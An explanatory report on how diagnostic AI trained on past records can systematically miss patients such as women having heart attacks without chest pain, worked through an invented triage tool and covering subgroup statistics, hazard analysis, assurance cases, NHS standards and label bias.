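# When a diagnostic AI works on past cases and misreads a new patient: causes, checks and oversight

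## A misread patient and the terms needed to analyse the case

A diagnostic AI tool is software that takes a patient's data, such as symptoms, a scan or a heart tracing, and returns a diagnosis, a probability of disease or an alert. Developers don't write its rules by hand but train a model on thousands of past cases, adjusting it until its outputs match the diagnoses that doctors recorded. The model can be very accurate on past cases and still misread the next patient, because the records may differ systematically from the truth about the patients the tool will be used on. This difference is called training bias, and the model learns it as if it were medical fact.

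The case used from here on is invented, including its numbers. An emergency department uses a triage tool that estimates the chance of a heart attack from symptoms, vital signs and the first electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A 58-year-old woman who is having a heart attack arrives with nausea, fatigue and breathlessness, but no chest pain. The tool does not flag her, so she waits with the non-urgent patients.

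Real patients like her are not rare. Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026) note in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, the consensus statement cardiologists use to define a heart attack, that many people lack the classical symptoms and that the ECG is often normal or inconclusive. In *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients*, Altstidl, Günes-Altan and colleagues (2025) classified the symptoms of 888 patients at one German centre, all of whom had heart attacks without ST-segment elevation, the most telling ECG sign. Nineteen per cent reported no chest discomfort (24% of the women, 17% of the men). Most of these patients were breathless instead; the rest had only other complaints, such as stomach pain or dizziness. The breathless group waited a median of 1,410 minutes between diagnosis and invasive treatment, compared with 298 for patients with chest discomfort,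 and 29.6% of them died in hospital, went into shock or needed a ventilator, compared with 10.6%. The delay seems to account for only about 8% of the difference in outcomes. The breathless patients were also older and more often diabetic. The registry included only people who had been diagnosed, so these figures leave out heart attacks that doctors missed altogether.

The share also depends on who takes the history. In *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, de Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues (2026) found neither chest pain nor upper abdominal pain in 4.8% of 3,501 heart attacks in Brazil. The figure was 3.2% where emergency physicians made the assessment and 11.0% where cardiologists did so by telemedicine. The two groups come from different years, so better record-keeping may explain part of the gap. Whatever the reason, a model that learns from the records gets only the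 symptoms somebody wrote down. The team also mentions that cardiology is moving away from the labels "typical" and "atypical" for chest pain. This report uses the labels only as shorthand for heart attacks with and without chest pain, respectively.

### The tool's record on past patients

Before any hospital bought the hypothetical tool, its developer tested it on 10,000 past patients. One in ten had had a heart attack, both among patients with chest pain and among those without it.

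| Presentation | Heart attacks | Flagged | Missed | No attack, not flagged | Sensitivity | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (9,000 patients) | 900 | 855 | 45 | 7,290 | 95% | 45/7,335 = 0.6% |
| Atypical (1,000 patients) | 100 | 45 | 55 | 810 | 45% | 55/865 = 6.4% |
| All (10,000 patients) | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 8,100 | 90% | 100/8,200 = 1.2% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 8,100 of 9,000. This is also 90%, and it is the same for patients with and without chest pain. A doctor with an unflagged patient wants to know the residual risk, which is the probability that the patient has the disease anyway. Neither sensitivity nor specificity gives this probability. The residual risk is 1.2% over all unflagged patients and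 6.4% for those without chest pain, about ten times the figure for those with it.

Before the tool ran, the doctor knew that every patient in the record had a 10% chance of a heart attack. When no flag appears, that chance drops to 0.6% for a patient with chest pain but only to 6.4% for the woman. The staff therefore learned rather little about her from the missing flag.

Patients without chest pain are a subgroup, a set of patients who share a feature. Sensitivity is 45% in this subgroup and 95% in the other patients. Because the subgroup accounts for only a tenth of the heart attacks, its low sensitivity is not apparent from the overall figure of 90%.

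All this assumes that somebody knows which patients really had heart attacks. The model learned from labels, the diagnoses recorded for past cases. Those labels should be judged against the reference standard, the best available test of whether a patient has the disease. For a heart attack, Mills and colleagues require a rise or fall in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, with at least one value above the upper limit for the patient's sex. They also require evidence that a lack of blood flow caused the damage, such as symptoms, ECG changes or imaging. A label can be wrong by that standard, since a doctor may have misdiagnosed a patient like the woman with "gastritis" and sent her home, but we will assume for now that all 10,000 labels are right.

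### Scores, thresholds and probabilities

The model gives each patient a score, and the tool flags those who score above a threshold that someone chose. A lower threshold would have caught more of the 55 missed atypical attacks, but each percentage point of specificity lost would have added 90 false alarms per 10,000 patients to the 900 that staff already have to work through.

Developers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the tool scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table allows a rough estimate. If the flag itself serves as the score and a tie counts as half a win, the AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. This is 0.90 for all patients, 0.925 for typical presentations and 0.675 for atypical ones,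 which is closer to chance than to the overall figure.

A tool is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom it assigns a 5% chance of disease, about 5 in 100 should have the disease. Suppose the triage tool printed "1.2%" beside every unflagged patient. That figure would be exactly right across all 8,200 of them, but it would be twice the true risk for patients with chest pain and about a fifth of the true risk for patients without it. A tool can therefore pass a calibration check on the whole population while being wrong for both groups within it.

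### Why a test on past cases mostly measures resemblance to the past

Developers usually produce test figures by splitting one collection of past cases into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and to settle the threshold. (Despite the name, this is not external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from a place or period that supplied no training data.) They hold back the test set until the end, and the published figures should come from it alone, because a model can score well on cases it has already seen without having learned anything useful for new ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) lists faulty splits and leaks between the sets among the errors that inflate reported accuracy.

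But even a faultless random split can't remove bias from the records, because it puts the same hospitals, years and habits of history-taking into every set. If triage nurses wrote down nausea only when a patient had no chest pain to report, the model learns from those notes and is then tested on more notes like them. A good score shows that the tool works on other patients from the same collection of records, but not whether next year's patients will resemble them.

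A distribution shift is a difference between the patients or data on which a tool was built and those on which it is used. The table shows how much effect a modest shift can have. Suppose the tool is moved to a hospital where 30% of patients arrive without chest pain instead of 10%, perhaps because more of them are elderly or diabetic, and nothing else changes. Of 1,000 heart attacks, 700 are now typical and 300 atypical, and the tool catches 665 of the typical ones and 135 of the atypical ones. Although the software is identical and performs as well as before within each group, sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, missed heart attacks double from 100 to 200, and the residual risk rises from 1.2% to 2.4%.

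### What an average permits anyone to believe about one patient

The developer's figures were correct, but "90% sensitivity" and "1.2% residual risk" are averages over patients, most of whom differ from the woman in the waiting room in the respect that matters most to this tool. It would be a mistake to read them as facts about her. A doctor who would accept a risk of 1 in 82 might well not accept 1 in 16, and can't tell from the headline figure which of the two applies to this patient.

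Toma and Yusupov argue that if a pneumonia detector with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags a patient, those figures are not enough to determine whether this patient is a true positive or a false alarm. That is correct, but it applies to every medical test, including troponin, and they concede that a well-calibrated model can still give a useful probability for an individual. Since certainty was impossible, the woman needed the right probability, and 6.4% is much closer to it than 1.2%.

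The figure for the 865 unflagged patients without chest pain is still an average, and some of them will be at higher risk than others. Altstidl and colleagues found that diabetes and anaemia were each associated with painless heart attacks independently of sex, so it would be reasonable to ask for the tool's record on diabetic women without chest pain. But the 45% sensitivity is based on only 100 heart attacks, and its 95% confidence interval already runs from roughly 36% to 55%. Restricting the group to diabetic women would leave a handful of cases, which would be consistent with almost any sensitivity. A narrower group describes the patient better but gives less reliable statistics, and there is no general rule for how narrow it should be. Separating patients by the presence or absence of chest pain is plainly worthwhile, because the difference it makes is far larger than the statistical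 noise.

### Ordinary and systematic misses

The tool missed 45 of the 900 typical heart attacks. If those 45 patients had nothing in common that anyone could have known beforehand, these are ordinary misses, which any imperfect test produces. Their harm has to be weighed against the tool's benefits, but they don't make a miss more likely for the next patient with chest pain. A systematic miss occurs in a group that could have been identified in advance, where the tool fails much more often. Future patients in that group will be missed at the same high rate.

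The woman's case alone does not show which kind of miss it was, but the tool's record does. If the tool missed 10% of heart attacks regardless of how patients presented, it would have failed to flag about 10 of the 100 atypical attacks, give or take 3. It missed 55, too many to be explained by chance. Had it done as well on atypical attacks as on typical ones, it would still have missed about 5 of the 100. So about 50 of the 55 misses, or nine in ten, are excess, and hers was probably one of them.

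A systematic error can have causes other than the training data. Chest pain is informative, so any reader, human or machine, has less to go on when a patient doesn't have it, and some of the gap between 95% and 45% might remain however good the data were. But in the registry of Altstidl and colleagues, the ECG showed signs of poor blood flow about as often in patients without chest discomfort (43% of those with breathlessness, 51% of those with other symptoms) as in those with it (47%). If that carries over, the ECG offers about as much evidence in a patient like the woman as in anyone else, and a tool that does this badly on her group is probably failing to use it. The usual reasons would be too few such patients in the training data, wrong labels among them, or a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in past records without being a sign of the disease. Better data can correct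 a training bias, but if the information is missing, the tool needs another input, such as an early troponin test.

Systematic errors can also be false positives. Toma and Yusupov cite X-ray classifiers, trained on patients of mixed ages, whose specificity fell sharply on children's wrists. Children have growth plates, bands of cartilage near the ends of their bones that adults lack.

### Diagnostic AI in clinical use

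The best public record of such tools is a list kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026. Of these, 1,230 are in radiology and 154 are in cardiovascular medicine, where a heart-attack tool would most likely belong. MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks the list, says typical uses include speeding up imaging, sorting CT scans so that serious conditions come first, and detecting possible heart arrhythmias. Speeding up imaging is not diagnosis, so the count overstates the number of diagnostic tools. According to Mesko, none of the entries uses generative AI.

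The number has other limitations. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that hosts the list, warns that the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds the devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that an updated version of an old device can get its own entry, and that authorisation does not mean a device has been adopted. The list does not record how many hospitals use any given tool, or on how many patients.

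A place on the list also doesn't mean that anyone has measured what the device does for patients. Mesko counts 1,553 entries that came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device cleared up to early December 2025. Thirty-four were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Manufacturers may hold more evidence, since the FDA says its public summaries omit most of what an application may contain. A hospital that wants the equivalent of the 6.4% for its own patients will often have to ask the manufacturer for it or calculate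 it from its own records.

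## Stating the safety claim and the evidence it needs

A hospital that has worked out the 6.4% for its own patients still has to decide whether 6.4% is too high. That depends on what its staff do with a patient whom the tool doesn't flag. If she gets a troponin test within the hour anyway, the missing flag costs her little, but if it puts her at the back of a six-hour queue, it may cost her life. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues argue in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), safety depends on the system around a model, the model's role in it, the environment and the hazards, so a claim about safety is a different thing from a claim about performance. Before anyone tests the tool, the developer and the hospital have to agree on what they are testing it for. For the invented triage tool, the agreement might read like this:

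| To settle before testing | Entry for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Help decide who needs a doctor at once; not for ruling out a heart attack |
| Intended patients | Adults whose symptoms could come from the heart, with or without chest pain |
| Users | Triage nurses who have had training on the tool |
| Place in the care pathway | After the first ECG, before any blood test |
| After a flag | A doctor sees the patient within 10 minutes |
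| After no flag | The patient joins the ordinary queue and has a troponin test before going home |

A developer could make the tool look better by rewriting the second row to limit the intended patients to those with chest pain. The 95% sensitivity would then hold for everyone in scope, and the tool's failure to flag the woman would no longer count against it. But she would still come to the desk, where a busy nurse could run the tool on her and be reassured when it raised no flag. A line in the manual would be a poor way to prevent this, and a screen that gives no result unless the patient has chest pain would work better. A 2023 NHS document, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, recommends that makers define the intended use and its limits from the outset, so that nobody uses the tool beyond them later.

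### How a missing flag could lead to a death

In a hazard analysis, a team traces a failure forward to the harm and checks each step for causes and for controls, the measures that could stop the chain. The healthcare supplement lists six techniques for this. In some of them, the team applies guidewords such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect" to each output. For the triage tool, an omission is a missing flag for someone who is having a heart attack, a late output is a flag that appears after the nurse has moved on, and an incorrect one might be a flag on the wrong patient's record. The supplement also advises involving clinicians, because engineers and safety specialists alone are unlikely to find the right hazards in time. A triage nurse would know, for instance, whether anyone checks the ordinary queue overnight.

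Here is the analysis for the omission only:

| Step | Possible causes | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does not flag a heart attack | Too few patients without chest pain in the training data; wrong labels; a shortcut; incomplete symptoms entered at the desk | A minimum sensitivity for this group, tested separately; no output when the data are too thin |
| The nurse sends the patient to the ordinary queue | The missing flag outweighs the nurse's own worry; crowding | Nurses may move anyone up without giving a reason; repeat ECGs in the queue |
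| A doctor discharges the patient early | The doctor treats the missing flag as a negative test; gastritis seems to fit | No discharge without a troponin result; the wording "not flagged", never "low risk" |
| The patient dies at home | Nobody follows up; the patient doesn't know when to come back | Written advice on returning; a call if a late result is abnormal |

The woman has reached the second row. How many patients like her reach the third depends heavily on people other than the developer. Of 1,000 patients without chest pain, the tool leaves 865 unflagged, 55 of whom are having a heart attack. Suppose doctors order troponin tests for 80% of the 865, more or less at random, and the test finds every attack. Then 173 patients go home untested, including 11 who are having a heart attack. A strict rule against discharging patients without a troponin result would reduce the 11 to zero without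 changing the software, but would require 173 more blood tests. The rule wouldn't shorten the hours that the 55 spend in the queue, because that requires the model to miss fewer of them.

### From a tolerable risk to a required sensitivity

Suppose the hospital decides that the residual risk may not exceed 2% among patients without chest pain. Take 1,000 of them again. A hundred are having a heart attack, and of the other 900 the tool leaves 810 unflagged, since its specificity is 90%. If it misses M of the attacks, the unflagged group contains 810 + M people and the residual risk is M/(810 + M). This stays at or below 2% only if M is no more than about 16.5. The tool may therefore miss at most 16.5% of the attacks, which means a sensitivity of at least 83.5%. In general, with prevalence p (the share of patients who have the disease), specificity Sp and a limit r on the residual risk:

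required sensitivity = 1 − r(1 − p)Sp / [p(1 − r)]

The tool has 45%. Even the top of its confidence interval, 55%, is nowhere near 83.5%, so the shortfall isn't noise. (Showing that an improved tool does meet the requirement would take many more than 100 heart attacks, a matter for validation on new patients.)

The required sensitivity of 83.5% applies only to this hospital and this limit. Where 20% of such patients have the disease, the tool would need 92.7%, and where 5% do, 65.1% would be enough. Loosening the limit to 5% would lower the requirement to 57.4%, which the tool still doesn't meet. Lowering the threshold for flagging patients would catch more attacks, but it would also raise the required sensitivity. If the extra flags cut specificity to 60%, the requirement rises to 89.0%, because fewer healthy patients remain in the unflagged group to dilute the missed attacks.

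The hospital also needs a limit on false alarms, which it can work out from the number of doctors on a shift. If the only limit were on residual risk, a tool could meet it by flagging every patient without chest pain, since nobody would be left unflagged. But that would send all 900 healthy patients to a doctor at once.

### Who sets the limit, and whether current care is a fair yardstick

The 2% limit is a judgement about how many missed heart attacks are worth accepting to spare other patients tests and delays, and no dataset can supply it. Picardi and Habli noted in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (2019) that there was no consensus on what is good enough for medical machine learning. The developer should not set the limit, because it gains from any limit its product meets, but it can say how many false alarms each limit would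 cause. The hospital's senior clinicians are better placed to choose, together with the nurses who run triage and with patients, who bear the harm. They should sign off on the limit before they see any test results, because it is very easy to find 6.4% tolerable once they are considering a tool with that figure.

One way to avoid the judgement is to require only that the tool be no worse than current care. Lee, Zhu and colleagues, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), observe that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated ones that nobody formally certified. Suppose triage nurses without the tool spot 40 of 100 atypical heart attacks and the tool spots 45, with the same specificity. The tool passes, although 1 in 16 of the patients it doesn't flag is having a heart attack. But a hospital that rejected the tool because of the 2% limit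 would keep missing 60 of these attacks instead of 55.

An overall comparison can also hide worse results for some patients. If nurses caught 85% of all heart attacks but 60% of the atypical ones, the tool, at 90%, would do better overall and still make things worse for people like the woman. Current care is also hard to measure. The patients it misses are largely never diagnosed, so a hospital that counts only recorded heart attacks will overestimate the share its nurses catch.

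Each standard is probably best used for a different decision. A hospital can use the comparison, made separately for each subgroup, to decide whether to switch the tool on, and the absolute limit to decide what staff may conclude from a missing flag. In the example with 45 against 40, the hospital might use the tool for the attacks it flags but forbid staff to treat a missing flag as a reason to let a patient without chest pain wait. Whether busy staff can follow that instruction is a question for the design of clinician oversight.

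### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. People who work on aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long written them, usually calling them "safety cases". Lee and colleagues describe three basic parts: claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

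The claim is that the triage tool is safe for patients with chest pain in this department, and the evidence is that it caught 95% of typical heart attacks among past patients. To support the claim with this evidence, someone has to argue that the department's patients resemble the past ones and that the labels were right. Both are assumptions until someone checks them. Safety engineers call a reason to give up a claim a defeater. Some defeaters show that the claim is false, as a measured sensitivity of 45% does here. Others show only that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If half the labels turned out to be wrong, for example, the tool might still be safe, but the test would not show whether it was.

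For the running case, the top claim is that the tool, used at triage as agreed, is acceptably safe for adults with a possible heart attack in this emergency department. It rests on at least five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | What would defeat it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among unflagged patients with chest pain, at most 2% have a heart attack | 45 of 7,335 past patients (0.6%) | Correct labels; similar patients here | Follow-up finds more attacks after discharge | Supported, on past cases |
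| Among unflagged patients without chest pain, at most 2% have a heart attack | 55 of 865 past patients (6.4%) | Correct labels; similar patients here | Sensitivity below 83.5% | **Refuted** |
| No unflagged patient goes home without a troponin result | A discharge rule | Staff keep to it when the department is full | Exceptions in the discharge records | No evidence yet |
| Doctors can see every flagged patient within 10 minutes | 1,800 flags per 10,000 patients | Enough doctors on every shift | Longer waits after a flag | No evidence yet |
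| Staff would notice if the tool got worse | A monitoring plan | The hospital learns the final diagnoses | Missed attacks that nobody links to the tool | No evidence yet |

The woman's case belongs in the second row of the table. One miss can't refute a claim about a rate, but the 55 misses on record do. The table would not have had this row if the developer had argued directly from "90% sensitivity" to "safe".

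Once the second claim no longer holds, neither does the top claim, unless someone changes the safety case. The hospital could exclude patients without chest pain from the intended use and block the tool for them, give them all an early troponin test whatever the tool's output, or wait for a retrained model. Each option needs new evidence. For example, the troponin option would need proof that the laboratory can return results quickly enough at night.

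### What was missing from the case for a retinal-disease system

Picardi and Habli applied the method to a much-praised deep-learning tool published by another research team. The tool reads three-dimensional scans of the retina from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissues, and another uses the map to suggest one of four levels of urgency for referral. Picardi and Habli wrote out the assurance case that the published study implied, using only the study itself.

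The performance evidence was strong. Using scans alone, the system matched the two best of eight experts and beat the other six. When the experts also had clinical notes and photographs of the back of the eye, the system matched the best five and beat the other three. It did well on scans from two makes of device.

But laying out the argument exposed several gaps. All the data came from one hospital's referral pathway, so there was no evidence that the results would carry over to another. The study presented the tissue map as a way for clinicians to understand the system's reasoning, but it was unclear how well the map did this, and Picardi and Habli marked the claim as still to be developed. Clinicians could inspect the map but not the step from the map to the referral. The whole argument was that the system performed as well as experts, and nothing connected this to patient harm or to how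 staff and organisations would behave around the tool.

Picardi and Habli worked from a published paper, so the developers may have had answers in their files. They also didn't test whether a hospital would have decided anything differently after reading their version. Still, an accuracy figure wouldn't reveal any of the gaps, and a reader of the original study could easily have missed them.

### Building the case with AMLAS

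The best-known method for writing such a case for machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which a group at the University of York developed. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues issued version 1 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* in February 2021, and the 2025 article by Paterson and colleagues sets it out for a journal. It takes the safety requirements from the hazard analysis as its starting point and has six stages, each of which produces a piece of the argument:

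1. Scoping. The team decides which safety requirements fall on the model. For the triage tool, catching atypical attacks does, while the rule on discharge falls on the doctors.
2. Requirements. The team translates these into properties it can measure in a model, such as 83.5% sensitivity without chest pain, and shows that the translation is faithful. It also sets requirements for robustness, for example with a noisy ECG.
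3. Data management. The team sets requirements for the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and checks the data against them.
4. Model learning. The developers train the model to meet the requirements and log the choices that matter, such as which kind of error they tried hardest to reduce.
5. Verification. Testers check the model against each requirement, on data that the developers have not had.
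6. Deployment. The team checks that the safety requirements still hold once the model is part of the working system, with its real users and equipment.

The process is iterative, so a team that found a sensitivity of 45% at verification would go back to the data to look for more patients without chest pain. AMLAS was written mainly for conventional models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say generative AI is not their primary concern.

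The healthcare supplement adds guidance that a general method leaves out. It warns that a high performance figure, such as the triage tool's 90%, may not show how well a system handles unusual forms of a disease. It asks makers to consider bias explicitly, since bias isn't named among the four data properties, and not to assume that old records from the target hospital are free of it. It also says the maker and the hospital should divide responsibility for integration, monitoring and changes. If a maker says it can monitor safety without the hospital's help, the hospital should ask for clear evidence.

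The supplement grew out of a small study. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), took two makers of healthcare AI through the six stages in three one-hour workshops each. One makes software that reads mammograms, and the other makes a model that predicts who will need unplanned hospital care. Both makers mostly inferred safety from performance figures, and neither derived its requirements explicitly from hazards in the wider system. The second maker's targets included an AUROC above 0.80, which the triage tool's overall 0.90 would easily meet. Laher and colleagues also found that AMLAS covers monitoring and later changes in too little detail.

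The reviewers concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare, but their conclusion deserves some caution because one of them had helped write AMLAS, the programme behind AMLAS paid for the review, and two companies are too few to represent an industry. The makers' admissions about their own practice are more convincing because they were unflattering.

### The NHS standards for makers and hospitals

In England, two standards require an assurance case for software of this kind. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy it. Under both, a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees the preparation of a clinical safety case that documents the risks and the measures against them. The current versions are DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, both from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management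 standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026).

The split between the two makes sense for the triage tool. Its maker writes one safety case for the product, but each hospital has to assess the risks of its own deployment. In the earlier example, the residual risk doubled when the tool moved to a hospital with more patients without chest pain. The maker's safety case would be the same for both hospitals, so only the second hospital's own assessment could reveal the increase.

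NHS England concedes that the standards do not adequately address AI, and it ran a consultation on revising them from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Their legal force may grow as well. For now, health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, but changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a revised version to demand compliance, and to bind IT suppliers too. (The statutory rules on medical devices are separate.)

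Many hospitals don't follow the standards. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025). Among the deployed digital tools for which they got assurance data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had none on record. The study covered all kinds of digital tools, most of them presumably not AI, and a tool without a safety case on record may still be safe. But a hospital that can't find the safety case for its triage tool has no way to check whether anyone considered patients without chest pain.

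### The objection that assurance cases are one-sided paperwork

A developer arguing that its own product is safe will tend to collect evidence that supports this, and the format of an assurance case does little to prevent it. The triage tool's developer could have written a case that cited only the overall figures, all of them correct, listed its assumptions neatly and concluded that the tool was safe, because the notation doesn't require anyone to separate patients by chest pain. Engineers may also see making the case as a chore. One maker in the study by Laher and colleagues said that its engineers want to deploy models and could regard safety as extra work.

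Defenders of assurance cases can accept all of this and answer that someone other than the author has to challenge the case, with access to the data and the power to refuse the tool. An emergency nurse who asked which heart attacks the tool would be most likely to miss could have found the gap in an afternoon. The doubts have to stay in the document, so that the refuted row and the rows without evidence are as visible as the supported one. The hospital also has to reopen the case after an event such as a missed heart attack. Lee and colleagues propose similar arrangements, with independent validators, a registry of approved cases and continual updates from monitoring.

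This seems right, but it relies heavily on the challenger. Picardi and Habli point to an old worry in safety engineering that independent assessors often know less about a new technology than its developers do. They also have little time. A follow-up to the NHS survey, which BMJ Group summarised in *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026), found that the average NHS trust had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers. The original survey found a mean of 107 digital tools per trust, so each full-time post covers roughly 80. Many officers fit the work around other duties. Some organisations refused to answer the original survey on grounds of crime prevention, which the researchers took as a sign that those organisations didn't understand what clinical safety meant.

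Oskrochi and colleagues counted documents rather than injuries, so their survey can't show whether assurance cases make patients safer. A useful study would compare missed diagnoses in hospitals where somebody had seriously challenged the case with those in hospitals that had only filed it. Until a hospital has such results, it should treat a safety case as a list of claims to check, starting with the data behind them.

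## Checking who is in the training data and whether the diagnoses are right

Two claims in the triage tool's safety case assume that the developer's past patients resemble the hospital's own and that their labels are right. The performance figures can't confirm either assumption, because they come from the same records and share their faults. Someone has to audit the records themselves for three kinds of bias. Representation bias means that some groups of patients are scarce in the data or appear only as clear-cut cases. Label bias means that doctors recorded the wrong diagnosis more often for some groups than for others. Measurement bias means that an instrument gave less accurate readings for some groups.

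### Why training sacrifices a small group

During training, the developer's software adjusts the model until its average error over all past patients is as small as possible. Every patient counts equally, so a group with a tenth of the heart attacks has only about a tenth of the influence on how the model treats heart attacks. Suppose training could arrive at either of two versions of the triage tool, both with 90% specificity:

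| | Typical attacks missed (of 900) | Atypical attacks missed (of 100) | All missed | Residual risk, typical | Residual risk, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 45 | 55 | 100 | 0.6% | 6.4% |
| Version B | 85 | 20 | 105 | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Version A is the existing tool, and it wins by five misses. Many doctors would prefer version B, which cuts the risk for unflagged patients without chest pain by more than half and leaves the others at 1.2%. But no doctor made this choice. It followed from counting every patient equally. (Real training minimises a smoother measure of error than a count of misses, but the majority dominates that measure too.)

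A model doesn't always have to trade one group against another. As Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, point out, a flexible enough model could learn the best rule for both groups at once. It may still fail to do so, because a handful of cases is too few to pin down the rule for the smaller group. They split a model's expected error within a group into three parts:

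expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias here means the gap between the best possible prediction and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this report. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Irreducible error would remain even with unlimited data, because the inputs don't fully determine who has the disease.

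Adding more patients of the neglected kind can reduce only the bias and the variance. Petersen and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study in which a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including collapsed lung, possibly because breast tissue obscures part of the image. The triage tool's developer can retrain it with increasing numbers of atypical patients and plot its sensitivity for them. If the curve is still rising, more data should help. If it has levelled off well below 83.5%, the tool probably needs another input.

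A dataset can also include plenty of patients without chest pain and still misrepresent them if it contains only the clear-cut cases. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias. Suppose 40 of the 100 atypical attacks showed clear signs on the first ECG, and the tool caught 34 of those but only 11 of the other 60. A developer who left out the unclear cases would report a sensitivity of 85% instead of 45%, and the tool would appear to meet the hospital's requirement of 83.5%. A developer can do this unintentionally, for example by collecting heart attack cases from the catheter laboratory, which patients reach only after a doctor has suspected the diagnosis.

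### Heart attacks missing from the records

The figures so far assume that the 10,000 labels are right. Suppose that 40 of the 900 atypical patients whom doctors recorded as disease-free were having heart attacks. The doctors diagnosed gastritis or anxiety and sent them home. The tool flagged none of the 40, because it had learned from similar records that such patients are healthy.

| Patients without chest pain | By the recorded labels | In truth |
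|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 100 | 140 |
| Flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 55 | 95 |
| Sensitivity | 45% | 45/140 = 32% |
| Residual risk | 55/865 = 6.4% | 95/865 = 11% |
| Sensitivity needed for a 2% residual risk | 83.5% | 88.8% |

The tool's outputs are the same in both columns. But the risk for an unflagged patient like the woman is 1 in 9 instead of 1 in 16, and the sensitivity the hospital should require is higher, because more of these patients are ill than anyone thought. Correcting the headline figure would hardly reveal the problem, as overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 87%.

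Ordinary testing can't find the 40 patients, because the test set contains the same doctors' mistakes and the model is marked correct when it misses these attacks. If a retrained model flagged 30 of the 40, the developer would see 30 new false alarms. Specificity in this group would appear to drop from 90% to 86.7%, and the developer could reasonably reject the better model on those figures.

Random mistakes in the labels do less damage than systematic ones, which teach the model the wrong rule. Petersen and colleagues explain that if labels are wrong purely by chance within a group, a model with enough data can still learn the right rule, although the test may then understate how good the model is.

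A label can also be a poor stand-in for what the developer wants to measure, even if it is recorded accurately. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) describe an algorithm that used past healthcare costs to measure how much care people needed. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill they were.

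### The chest X-ray study and its critics

The best-known study of this problem in diagnostic AI is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The team trained a standard type of image-reading network on each of three public American collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images). The models predicted whether an X-ray had "no finding", meaning none of the diseases on a list. The team defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with at least one disease label whom the model classified as "no finding". They used a single threshold for everyone within each collection and averaged the results of five training runs. Average AUROCs over all the labels ranged from 0.81 to 0.86.

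In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often more common still among patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models tended towards "no finding" for them rather than simply reading their X-rays less accurately. In the collection from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates of underdiagnosis. That result is uncertain because the test set held only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits people because they have an illness under study there, so its patients are an unusual group.

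Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how likely patients labelled "no finding" were to have a disease. This risk tended to be lower for women than for men and lower for the young than for the old, the reverse of the underdiagnosis pattern. Both results can hold because far fewer young patients are ill. Young women who had a disease were more likely to be missed, even though a smaller share of the young women labelled "no finding" had one.

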